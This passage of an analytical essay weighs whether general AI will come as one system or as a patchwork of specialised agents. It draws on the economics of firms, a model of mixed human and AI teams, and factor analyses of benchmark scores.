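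Hanson collected the views of other critics who thought tasks would be lumpy. Rohin Shah expected services to come first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single system trained end to end to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Peter McCluskey thought that in the search for a cancer cure, Drexler's proposal to divide the work into narrower goals and check each one might delay the cure by hours or months. He hadn't found a realistic case in which the delay would give people a strong incentive to use a single agent instead, but this one came close enough to unsettle him.

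Hanson answered with the economics of firms. A company usually does better to make something itself than to buy it when the thing needs tight coordination with the company's main decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, but most scholars now think even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large. Hanson thought Drexler's critics were making a similar mistake about software. For anyone who worries about large AI firms, he recommended removing things that favour size, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them.

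The make-or-buy test is useful because it gives different answers for different tasks. Writing Ngo's essay fails on both counts, because his understanding kept changing and he could hardly have specified it in a contract. Translating a manual passes easily. If most valuable work is like translating a manual, services can stay separate.

But human firms may stay small because of human limits. People can attend to only so many colleagues, lose information when they explain things, and have their own careers to think about. Copies of a program might avoid much of this, which would make one big system easier to coordinate, but easier communication would also make it easier to buy from strangers. The outcome depends on which effect is larger, and we can't infer that from past experience with firms.

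### The patchwork AGI argument

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues extended Drexler's argument to language-model agents. They argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, because today's agents have uneven skills, the best models are expensive, and agents can pass work to one another using shared standards.

They start from the uneven abilities of current models. General intelligence requires perception, memory, reasoning, an understanding of other minds and much else, and they judge that no single model has come close to covering all of these convincingly. They add that most models can't handle software tasks that take a skilled person more than about three hours. That figure is out of date for the strongest systems, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A patchwork of agents also can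 make up for this unevenness only if the agents have different weaknesses.

Some of the differences come from the harness. A developer who builds a harness for one field includes that field's knowledge and usual order of reasoning, which often makes the system worse at other tasks. Tomašev and colleagues expect orchestrators to route each task to the agent with the best skills or tools, and to break a task into parts when no single agent can do all of it.

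The argument from cost is that a frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues think specialised models might still cost slightly less even if frontier models became much cheaper. But falling prices shrink the saving in absolute terms. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. Suppose a general model does a job for one dollar and a specialist does it for 20 cents. If both prices fall fourfold a year, the 80-cent difference shrinks to 1.25 cents after three years. That still matters to a company that runs the job a million times, but an occasional user will hardly bother to find and check a specialist. The saving would last longer if new frontier models needed much more computing power, which Genewein and colleagues consider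 possible.

Standards such as MCP and Agent2Agent make it easier to connect agents. If connecting them remains difficult, the network stays sparse and general capability arrives later. If it becomes almost effortless, Tomašev and colleagues think businesses might adopt agents so quickly that the network becomes complex before anyone has built safeguards for it. They compare this with the adoption of electricity and information technology, when firms first had to reorganise and measured productivity dipped before it rose.

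Tomašev and colleagues' main example is a financial report produced by a group of agents. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C reads the filings and extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A writes the summary. They say the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

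The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents differ mainly in their tools, and a single agent with a search engine, a document parser and a place to run code might do the whole job. The group would have an advantage if the filings were too long for one model to handle at once, or if a specialist read them more accurately. Tomašev and colleagues mention limits of this kind, but a trial would have to establish whether they affect performance here.

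The uneven skills and the connecting standards are well documented. The claim that specialists will stay cheaper is an economic argument made without comparing prices, and the financial report is a made-up example. The largest step in the argument is from many useful combinations to a network that can do everything people do. Tomašev and colleagues call this a hypothesis and say their safety framework is meant for a future large-scale network, not for present-day agents.

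### How anyone would recognise a patchwork

The developer of a single general model can test it and announce the result, but a patchwork might have no owner and no clear arrival date. It could grow slowly as agents acquire skills, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues also think it might emerge without a central orchestrator, if agents find one another and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

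Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough kinds of thinking to count as general. Observers could track the most complex tasks that the best groups complete and measure how often new partnerships lead to new abilities. They could also check the pattern of exchanges for "intelligence cores", the paper's term for stable groups of agents that communicate heavily. Because the change might be continuous, the researchers recommend tracking growth rates as well as setting thresholds.

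The network may also include people. If agents set the goals, coordinate the work and hire humans only for narrow or physical tasks, Tomašev and colleagues would call the result a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

These criteria are hard to apply without defining "alone". The document reader can't rank bridges if it has nowhere to run code, but it may be able to once its owner adds that tool, in which case the network has achieved nothing its members couldn't. A fair test would give each agent all the group's tools and as much computing power as the whole group uses. Heavy communication is a weaker sign, since a company running ten thousand copies of one general model would also produce it.

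Tomašev and colleagues point out that software agents may coordinate better than people because they exchange information quickly and may be copies of one model, which reduces the risk that they work at cross purposes. But copies have mostly the same skills, so combining them adds few new ones. Agents that differ more would add more skills, though they may also be harder to combine.

### A coder, a writer and the size of a firm

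*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models both of these effects mathematically to determine which combinations of people and AI would survive as firms in a competitive market. Its introductory example has fourteen people. Six are coders, with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing. Six are writers with the opposite skills, and two are coordinators with a skill of 1 at both.

The product needs both skills, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills:

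competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ average coding skill + 1 ÷ average writing skill)

A low score in one skill pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. A coder who scores 9 in coding and 1 in writing has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5, even though nobody in it has become better at anything. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence.

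Each person also has a coordination ability, which is 0.75 for coders and writers and 0.97 for coordinators. It determines how well output holds up as a firm grows. In a firm of m workers with average coordination c,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c ÷ (1 + m)

The exponential term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which are large at first and then level off. The next term represents what workers gain by building on their colleagues' output, and the division by 1 + m represents attention spread over more people. Output per worker is highest when

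best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

For c = 0.75, a firm's best size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6. The best size is between 16 and 17 at c = 0.9, 174 at 0.99 and 1,749 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as c approaches 1. The formula doesn't include competence, so more skilled workers raise a firm's output but leave its best size unchanged.

| Arrangement | Competence | Output per worker | Total output |
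|---|---|---|---|
| Six coders in one firm, six writers in another | 1.8 | 5.0 | 59.5 |
| All twelve in one mixed firm | 5 | 13.2 | 158.9 |
| Two mixed firms of six | 5 | 13.8 | 165.3 |
| Two mixed firms of six, each with a coordinator | 4.4 | 13.0 | 182.0 |

Mixing the skills nearly triples output, while splitting the twelve people into two firms adds only 4 per cent. The coordinators lower the average skill but raise total output by 16.7 units, or more than 8 each, compared with about 2.3 each if they worked alone. A benchmark that tested these fourteen people one at a time would rank the coordinators last and fail to measure most of their value, and the same could happen with AI agents.

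### When copies of one AI enter the market

Imas and colleagues then let firms rent as many copies of an AI as they like, at a cost of 1 each. Every copy has the same skills, so a thousand copies are no more competent than one.

The first case is an AI that matches the average person working alone, with a competence of about 1.7 and a coordination ability of 0.78. The best AI-only firm has about seven copies and, by the formula, produces about 5 units per copy, compared with 13 in the mixed human teams. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but their wages fall because the AI firms expand supply and lower the price of the product.

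An AI can be more competent than every individual but less competent than a team. If it has a skill of 4 at both coding and writing, its competence is 4, which is more than twice that of any person in the example but below the mixed team's 5. Imas and colleagues also consider an AI that exceeds every human at both skills while its coordination stays the same. Its best firm size is still about seven. Human coordinators then become more valuable than coders and writers, since each coordinator raises the output of several highly productive copies.

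The human team's advantage can disappear well before AI coordination reaches 1. In one case, Imas and colleagues assume that people won't work for less than 1 each, which is also what an AI copy costs. They keep both of the AI's skills at 4 and raise only its coordination. Near 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and the number of employed specialists drops from twelve to zero. An AI firm at 0.85 produces about 13.7 units per copy, almost exactly the human team's 13.8, because better coordination supports a larger firm and makes up for the AI's lower competence. The best size for such a firm is only about eleven copies, so small AI firms displace the human teams long before a giant one appears.

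Replacement can also be gradual. In another case, the AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill level rises from 3 to 3.4. As it rises, a firm that employs both people and AI sheds its human specialists, and the last of them leave when the skill level is near 3.3.

Giant firms arise when coordination exceeds 1, because a larger firm then always produces more per copy than a smaller one. In a large enough market, one AI-only firm then supplies almost everything. Some human specialists can keep their jobs in a small market, where there isn't enough demand for a giant to benefit from its size. If coordination keeps improving, the giant eventually needs fewer copies to produce all that customers want to buy, so it shrinks.

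Imas and colleagues prove that this threshold is sharp for a market that grows without limit, but it could be hard to notice in a market of ordinary size. A very large AI firm's total cost grows roughly as output to the power 1 ÷ c. At c = 1.1, doubling output multiplies total cost by about 1.88, so the cost per unit falls by only 6 per cent. Output would have to double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold, to nearly halve the cost per unit. Imas and colleagues expect regulation, limited capacity, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers to prevent a single firm from taking over in practice, and they stress that their scenarios aren't forecasts.

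### The assumptions behind the takeover

Several assumptions produce these results:

- There is one type of AI, and any firm can rent any number of copies at a fixed price. The supply of people is fixed.
- Members' skills average out, and a shortage of one skill holds back the whole firm. With an ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean, a lone coder would already have a competence of 5 and mixing would add nothing.
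- Coordination is a single number for each agent, and a firm's coordination is the average. One member who garbles every hand-over therefore does limited damage, whereas in a real chain of tools that member could ruin the result.
- New firms can enter freely, and active firms make no profit. One firm dominates only because it is more efficient, without any help from market power or collusion.
- The constant of 1.75 and the exact curve are illustrative. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little ad hoc and prove their main results under more general conditions, but figures such as 0.85 and eleven copies depend on it.

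The first assumption matters most for the idea that capability is assembled from specialists. Human teams have the mosaic advantage in this model because only humans differ from one another. If one developer sold an AI with skills of 9 and 1 and another sold an AI with skills of 1 and 9, a mixed AI team would also reach a competence of 5. The model doesn't include such a market. It covers only competition between one general AI and groups of people, so a victory for the AI doesn't show that general models beat specialised ones.

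The model also describes concentration among firms that use AI, not among the developers who build it. A market with thousands of small firms would count as fragmented even if they all rented the same system.

### The case for diverse groups

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that differences between AI agents will matter most for scientific breakthroughs. They expect groups of agents that reason differently to search more widely, avoid settling too early on a wrong answer, and combine caution with boldness in a way no single agent can.

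The argument for wider search relies on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that under certain conditions a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. For example, suppose several programs are looking for the highest point along a numbered row. The height is 5 at position 0, 6 at position 2, 9 at position 5, and below 5 everywhere else. A program that checks only the position three steps ahead gets stuck at position 0, because position 3 is lower, and a hundred copies of it would get stuck there too. A program that checks two steps ahead can move to position 2, and from there the first program can reach the top at position 5.

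The two programs succeed together because both can recognise a higher point and one can continue exactly where the other stopped. Scientific ideas are harder to compare and hand over. An agent with an unusual approach may find the right path but fail to convince the others, or pass on a summary that leaves out the essential detail.

Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate the danger of settling too early with the history of stomach ulcers. Early studies seemed to support excess acid as the cause, and an influential 1954 study appeared to rule out bacteria. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis, but a few kept working on it and in the 1980s produced the decisive evidence that it was correct. A more uniform field might have abandoned the hypothesis altogether.

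Singer and Garzino Demo use the Wright brothers to answer the objection that AI can only repeat patterns in its training data. A model trained on late nineteenth-century evidence might well have concluded that powered flight was impossible. They reply that most experts concluded much the same, and that the field succeeded because a few people pursued an unlikely approach while others stayed cautious. A group of AI agents could divide these roles in the same way.

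Singer and Garzino Demo chose these examples from among successes and report no experiments with AI. The examples show that diverse fields can succeed, but not how often equally diverse fields failed or how a single researcher with far greater ability would have done.

Singer and Garzino Demo are strict about which AI systems count as diverse. Many leading language models use a mixture of experts, a design that sends each piece of text to a few of the model's sub-networks. Developers train all of these together to reduce one overall error, so Singer and Garzino Demo expect the sub-networks to have the same blind spots. They have a similar doubt about asking one model to criticise its own answer. If the model's training data lacked information about a chemical reaction, its internal critic will probably lack it too.

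This fits poorly with another part of their proposal. They describe three ways to make agents differ: adding randomness to their answers, giving them different instructions, and building them from different data or designs. They say instructions alone, such as telling one agent to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist, can bring the benefits of different perspectives. That may well widen the search, but by their own argument it can't supply knowledge the underlying model lacks. For that, the group needs agents built in different ways.

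Singer and Garzino Demo also suggest separate groups that publish results and check one another's work, with rewards for agents that successfully depart from the majority. In a hierarchy, a cautious managing agent might suppress a strange idea before anyone has developed it. Uncoordinated companies may not produce such an arrangement. Singer and Garzino Demo observe that developers currently compete for the top of the same leaderboards, which rewards building a better single model. Many independent companies could therefore end up with less variety than one company that set out to create it.

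### Differences between agents and the cost of combining them

These accounts disagree most about the drawbacks of diversity. Singer and Garzino Demo expect groups of AI agents to avoid the friction of human teams, with computing overhead that is manageable and often negligible. Imas and colleagues cite experiments in which current groups of agents lose information at hand-overs and duplicate work, and an estimate that a group's output grows only as its size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. They add that this estimate understates the value of groups because it ignores the time saved by working in parallel.

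Their formula can also compare a general AI with a team of specialist AIs. Suppose the general AI has a skill of 4 at both tasks, and the team is half AI coders and half AI writers, at the same cost per copy. The specialists' competence is 5, a quarter higher. If the general AI's copies coordinate at 0.85 and the specialists only at 0.75, the two groups produce almost the same output per copy. A small change in how well the specialists hand over work would then determine which group produces more.

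The result is just as sensitive to how much the agents differ. If a system with a skill of 7 at coding and 3 at writing replaces the AI writer, the team's average skills become 8 and 2, and its competence falls from 5 to 3.2, below that of the general AI. The team still has two different products from two developers, but their skills are too similar for them to help each other much.

Imas and colleagues propose that benchmarks measure how output changes with the number of identical copies of an AI, while the computing power for each copy stays fixed. This would help estimate how well an AI coordinates with itself. It would leave out the benefit of mixing different models and any extra difficulty they have working together. Measuring those effects would require repeating the test with agents from several developers.

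## What the statistics of test scores show

Mixing models from several developers helps only if the models are good at different things. The most plentiful evidence on whether they are comes from tables of benchmark scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. If the same models lead in every column, as the few-generalists picture predicts, a mixed group has few differences to exploit.

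### How a table becomes a component

Tests use different scales, so an analyst first rescales each test's scores to an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Twelve tests then have a total variance of 12. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across the models, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Its variance is called its eigenvalue, and dividing the eigenvalue by the number of tests gives the component's share of the total variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most, under the same condition, while having no correlation with the earlier components.

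The calculation is easy if all the tests correlate equally. Suppose there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r. There is then no reason to weight one test more than another, so each gets a weight of 1 ÷ √K. The plain sum of the columns has a variance of K from the tests themselves, plus K(K − 1)r from the pairs, and the weights divide this total by K. The first component's variance is therefore 1 + (K − 1)r, and

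share of the first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

With twelve tests that all correlate at 0.79, this is 9.69 ÷ 12, or about 81 per cent.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found nearly the same figure in real scores. The twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the total variance, with an eigenvalue of 9.53. The formula comes so close because this share depends mostly on the average correlation, so the two numbers count as one piece of evidence.

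The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the share is 62.5 per cent with four tests and 51 per cent with forty. Even four uncorrelated tests give 25 per cent, because each of the four components accounts for an equal share.

Chance inflates the largest eigenvalues in small tables, so analysts use parallel analysis, in which they keep a component only if its eigenvalue is higher than in 95 per cent of random-number tables of the same size. For Zhu's table, the thresholds were 1.79 for the first component and 1.57 for the second. The first component's eigenvalue was far above its threshold, while the second's, at 0.91, was well below.

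Many studies use a closely related method called factor analysis. It describes only the variance that the tests have in common, so its percentages are shares of a smaller total.

### One factor on the leaderboards

Zhu's scores came from Artificial Analysis, a leaderboard whose operator runs every model through the same tests. On 6 July 2026, it listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons before answering. Zhu kept the 421 with enough scores but based the main conclusions on the 96 that had results on all twelve tests.

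Four of the tests imitate paid work. GDPval, for example, uses head-to-head comparisons on professional tasks, and τ³-Banking requires an agent to complete banking procedures under a written policy. The other eight cover science questions, research programming, long documents and following instructions. The four work tests correlated almost as strongly with the academic tests as with one another, and they did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. If office work needed a separate ability, the work tests should have correlated much more with one another than with the rest.

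*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a single factor, which accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten tests. Its scores came from the same leaderboard, however, so the result is closer to a second analysis of the same data than to an independent confirmation.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them, so any claim about how many abilities models have should include the rule used. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues used a more permissive rule and found eight among 60. On Zhu's own table, parallel analysis gives one factor, but a criterion that rewards closeness of fit gives four.

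Zhu also tested whether a single number is enough to predict a model's score on a test left out of that number. He hid one of the four work tests, summarised the other eleven tests, and used the summary to predict the hidden scores of models not used in the fitting. A plain average of the eleven tests accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81 per cent. The gain was small but distinguishable from zero, and a similar gain appeared for most of the academic tests.

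This does not contradict the single factor. Parallel analysis tests whether a second dimension is larger than chance would produce in a table of 96 rows, and a dimension can fail that test and still improve a prediction slightly. The gain appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods based on decision trees. The prediction was also easier than it sounds, because the eleven remaining tests included some closely related to the hidden one. For Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, they included Terminal-Bench Hard. Zhu did not run the stricter version, which would hide all four work tests together.

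### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number per model is a reasonable summary. One such number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, combines 41 benchmarks on one scale so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. An old model and a new one may share no benchmarks, but each shares some with models released in between, and those overlaps show how difficult the benchmarks are relative to each other.

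The method comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39 per cent on the first and 25 per cent on the second, and a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 per cent. The score rises from 20 to 80 per cent over about 35 points on the index for WeirdML, but over only about 13 for ARC-AGI.

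The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other value. A difficulty of 145.4 measures how hard the test is for AI models, not for people.

The index's formula gives each model only one capability, so a second ability would show up only as a poor fit. The fit is good, and Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for those in different categories.

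### A small second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined whether the scores behind the index reflect anything besides general capability. The first component accounted for about half the variance, with positive weights of similar size on all the main benchmarks. This is much less than Zhu's 79 per cent, but the two tables cover different tests and models, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

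The second component was borderline by parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named it "Claudiness".

Later scores partly support this. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general index with versions that use only software or only mathematics benchmarks. Claude models have consistently done better at software than their general index would predict, and worse at mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since it was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

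These subject scores can be used to compare models, but not to compare how fast different subjects have improved. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method rescales every subject's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Even if coding had improved twice as fast as mathematics across the industry, the two subject indices would still rise at the same overall pace.

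So developers do affect what their models are good at, but the effect is small compared with the general component. A team that combined Claude with an OpenAI model would be combining two systems with mostly similar scores.

### Whether the factor has weakened

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and has since declined. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and divided the models into four periods. For each period, he calculated the first component of the scores on four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The table adds the share that the equal-correlation formula would give.

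| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share that Krakauer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through many steps before they answer. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared then, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot. If so, the models are growing less alike, and a mixed group of them would have more to gain.

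Four models are too few to show that the general factor split. Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with four models and four tests, and he calls the split a descriptive observation. In his random tables of seven models and four tests, one in twenty has a first component of 64 per cent or more, and chance has an even larger effect with only four models. A first component of 64 per cent in the last period therefore doesn't show that a general factor still existed.

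The fall from the second period to the third has better support. The share went from 92 to 77 per cent across five tests, including the newly added GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions), with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers beginning to specialise in different designs, tools and kinds of training. But these models came out before the reasoning models did, so reasoning can't be the cause. The samples are also still tiny.

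The factor could also have weakened because old tests no longer separate new models. By 2024, the best models were approaching full marks on several of these benchmarks. If most models score between 90 and 95 per cent on a test, the differences between them are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer points out that a test loses its value for this kind of analysis once models reach its ceiling.

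Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills. He subtracted the first component from the scores of 19 models on the five tests and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a sign that, apart from the general factor, strength in one skill comes at the expense of another.

Most of that result follows from the subtraction. The five tests had almost equal weights, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above zero on one test must be below zero on others. If five quantities vary equally and always add up to zero, their average correlation is −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25, whatever skills the tests measure. The individual correlations may be more informative than the average. GPQA Diamond and MATH stayed positively correlated, as did GSM8K and HumanEval, which suggests that hard reasoning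 and routine execution are slightly different abilities.

### What makes the factor look larger

Release date is the most obvious reason that scores on different tests correlate. Old models do badly on nearly everything and new ones do well, so any two tests will correlate in a table that covers several years. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time-horizon measurements, which run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart in age rank in the same order on almost any test.

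Improvement over time could produce a dominant factor even if the skills had nothing else in common. If release date accounted for 60 per cent of the variance in every test, and the rest of each score were unrelated to any other test, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.6 and the first component of twelve tests would account for 63 per cent of the variance. The 60 per cent figure is plausible, since Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in his five tests.

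The factor shrinks but does not vanish when the time trend is removed, so the trend does not fully explain it. In Krakauer's pooled data, the first component's share of the variance across five tests falls from 90 to 77 per cent, and all the correlations stay positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variance falls from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent.

Zhu's estimate of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval running from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33. When Zhu kept one configuration of each model, which removed only seven of the 96 rows, the starting share rose to 90.2 per cent and the fall grew to 24 points. The existence of a large common factor is much better established than any estimate of its size.

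Removing the trend can also remove too much, because some of the improvement in newer models may be the general ability in question. The amount of ability the tests share probably lies between the raw figure, which includes every joint improvement as general ability, and the adjusted figure, which excludes any improvement that came with time.

Model size raises a similar problem. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of openly available models, whose sizes are public, is largely a stand-in for size. Larger models did better at most things. This doesn't explain how the factor works, because a larger model might have one stronger general ability or more room for many separate ones.

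Overlapping training data could also raise the correlations. Most developers collect much the same public text, which covers law, chemistry and programming. If one developer uses more of this text than its rivals, or trains a model that absorbs more of it, that model improves in all three subjects together. Identical data alone would not have this effect, because it wouldn't make any model better than another. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at and prepare for all of them, as Krakauer notes.

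The results also depend on which tests are included. Suppose that eleven tests measure reading and correlate at 0.9, and a twelfth measures drawing and correlates with none of them. The first component has a variance of 1 + 10 × 0.9 = 10, or 83 per cent of the total. Drawing has an eigenvalue of 1, which would be classed as noise under parallel analysis in a table the size of Zhu's. With six tests of each kind, the same models would produce two equal components of 46 per cent, one for reading and one for drawing. All the pairs in Zhu's table correlate positively, so it contains no test as isolated as drawing, but an ability that nobody has written a test for would not appear in it.

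The same goes for the choice of models. To appear in Zhu's main analysis, a system has to answer science questions, write programs and carry out banking procedures. Programs that predict protein shapes or play Go can't take most of these tests, so the leaderboards leave out the systems that the scatter picture describes. The general factor is good evidence that general-purpose language models resemble one another, but we can learn little from it about how much of the world's AI is general-purpose.

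### People in the same table

Correlations don't depend on averages. If every model lost 40 points on a test of visual puzzles, the test would correlate with the others as before, because the models would keep their relative positions. A weakness that all models share therefore makes the test look difficult but doesn't show up as a second dimension.

Adding people to the table exposes such a weakness. Suppose that three models score 20, 40 and 60 on visual puzzles and 40, 60 and 80 on graduate science. The two tests correlate perfectly, and one dimension describes the models without loss. Adding three people who each score 90 on the puzzles and 25 on the science lowers the correlation from 1 to about −0.53. The table now needs two dimensions, because the people rank above the models on the puzzles and below them on the science, and no single ranking can represent both.

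Real scores follow this pattern. Most people score almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles on which models have done poorly. But on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, where guessing would score 25 per cent, skilled people without the relevant training score 22 per cent, specialists about 81 per cent, and the best model about 95 per cent.

In September 2026, researchers extended the Epoch index to handle such cases. Their version scores every test-taker on four abilities instead of one, and includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the models. It weights the abilities differently for each benchmark, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the four abilities fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long tasks on a computer)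 and legacy question answering (older tests).

On the science axis, the best models scored above every group of people. The researchers think this reflects breadth of recall more than ability to do science. On the puzzle axis, the best models probably scored above average adults but below the experts. People also led on the older question-answering tests, but nobody has run those on recent models, so that lead is weak evidence about how people compare with current models.

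The four axes are based on sparse data. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, or about six for each test-taker. At first, repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. They gave consistent results only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as less qualified people at every skill, and that a new release in a family of models is usually better than the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis.

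Both assumptions make abilities rise together, so the model cannot measure how closely they correlate. It predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis could. But the single axis had to fit people and AI models at once, the case that one dimension fits worst, and much of the improvement may come from that. The result supports the view that AI models and people have different profiles, though it is weaker evidence that AI models differ from one another along four dimensions.

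Haznitrama and colleagues found differences of the same kind within single tasks. They gave ten models and small groups of people three psychological tests of particular mental abilities. In one, a token is hidden under one of several boxes, and the player must find it without reopening boxes that can't contain it. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had that record, but some still scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5 scored 0.63 with pictures alone and 0.99 when text accompanied them.

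The researchers conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the game, while models struggle to use information they already have. But GPT-5 may mostly have had difficulty reading the picture, since the text added no new facts about the game.

This kind of unevenness is compatible with a dominant general factor. If all models read text better than pictures, they can differ from people in the same way and still rank consistently from worst to best across tests. A business that wants to replace a person's whole job would notice the weakness with pictures at once, and combining models wouldn't fix it because they all share it.

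### Two readings of a dominant factor

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension captures so much of the variation in test scores. In what it calls the deep world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that one ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many abilities that must each be improved separately, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all together.

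One integrated system and many separate capabilities can produce the same correlations between test scores. Suppose three laboratories work on coding, law and chemistry. The first spends $1 million on each subject, the second $2 million and the third $3 million, and every score depends only on the money spent on that subject. The third laboratory's model will be the best at all three subjects and the first's the worst. The scores will be perfectly correlated, and a single component will explain all the variance, even though work on coding never improved a model's score in law. Controlling for release date wouldn't remove the correlations, since the three models could have come out on the same day.

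Psychologists have argued over a similar question for more than a century. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence to explain the pattern. As Krakauer recounts, critics replied that such correlations also arise if every test draws on an overlapping sample of many small abilities. The first principal component of people's scores typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. Psychologists agree that this component exists but still disagree about what causes it.

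Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and as a result its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This counts against a pure version of the deep world, in which a developer could not favour one subject at all, but few people would defend that version. A strong general ability with some local differences fits the scores just as well as the contingent world does. The recent narrowing of Claude's mathematics gap doesn't distinguish between the two worlds either, because Anthropic may have worked specifically on mathematics, or the improvement may have come from making the model better overall.

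Epoch AI gives more weight to what developers buy. Developers spend heavily on specialised training material, including simulated workplaces for particular industries, which would be odd if any training improved every capability. But they might buy it even if its benefits spread widely, because the tasks most like the training would improve most.

One test that Epoch AI proposes is whether an unusual benchmark that no developer has prepared for follows the general factor. The trials by Haznitrama and colleagues come fairly close to this. Across ten models, the combined score on their three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks, which favours the deep world. With so few models, the true correlation could lie between about 0.5 and 0.97. One of the three tests, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had almost no correlation with the general average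 (0.09), as one would expect in the contingent world. All three are also adapted from well-known tests, and nobody outside the laboratories can tell how much similar material the models saw in training.

Both readings are compatible with a few developers building general systems. If the contingent reading is right, those systems stay general only as long as their developers can pay for every skill. A smaller firm that put all its money into one field could overtake them there, and there would be real specialists to connect, as in the assembly picture. If the deep reading is right, the same firm would lose to any developer with a better general model.

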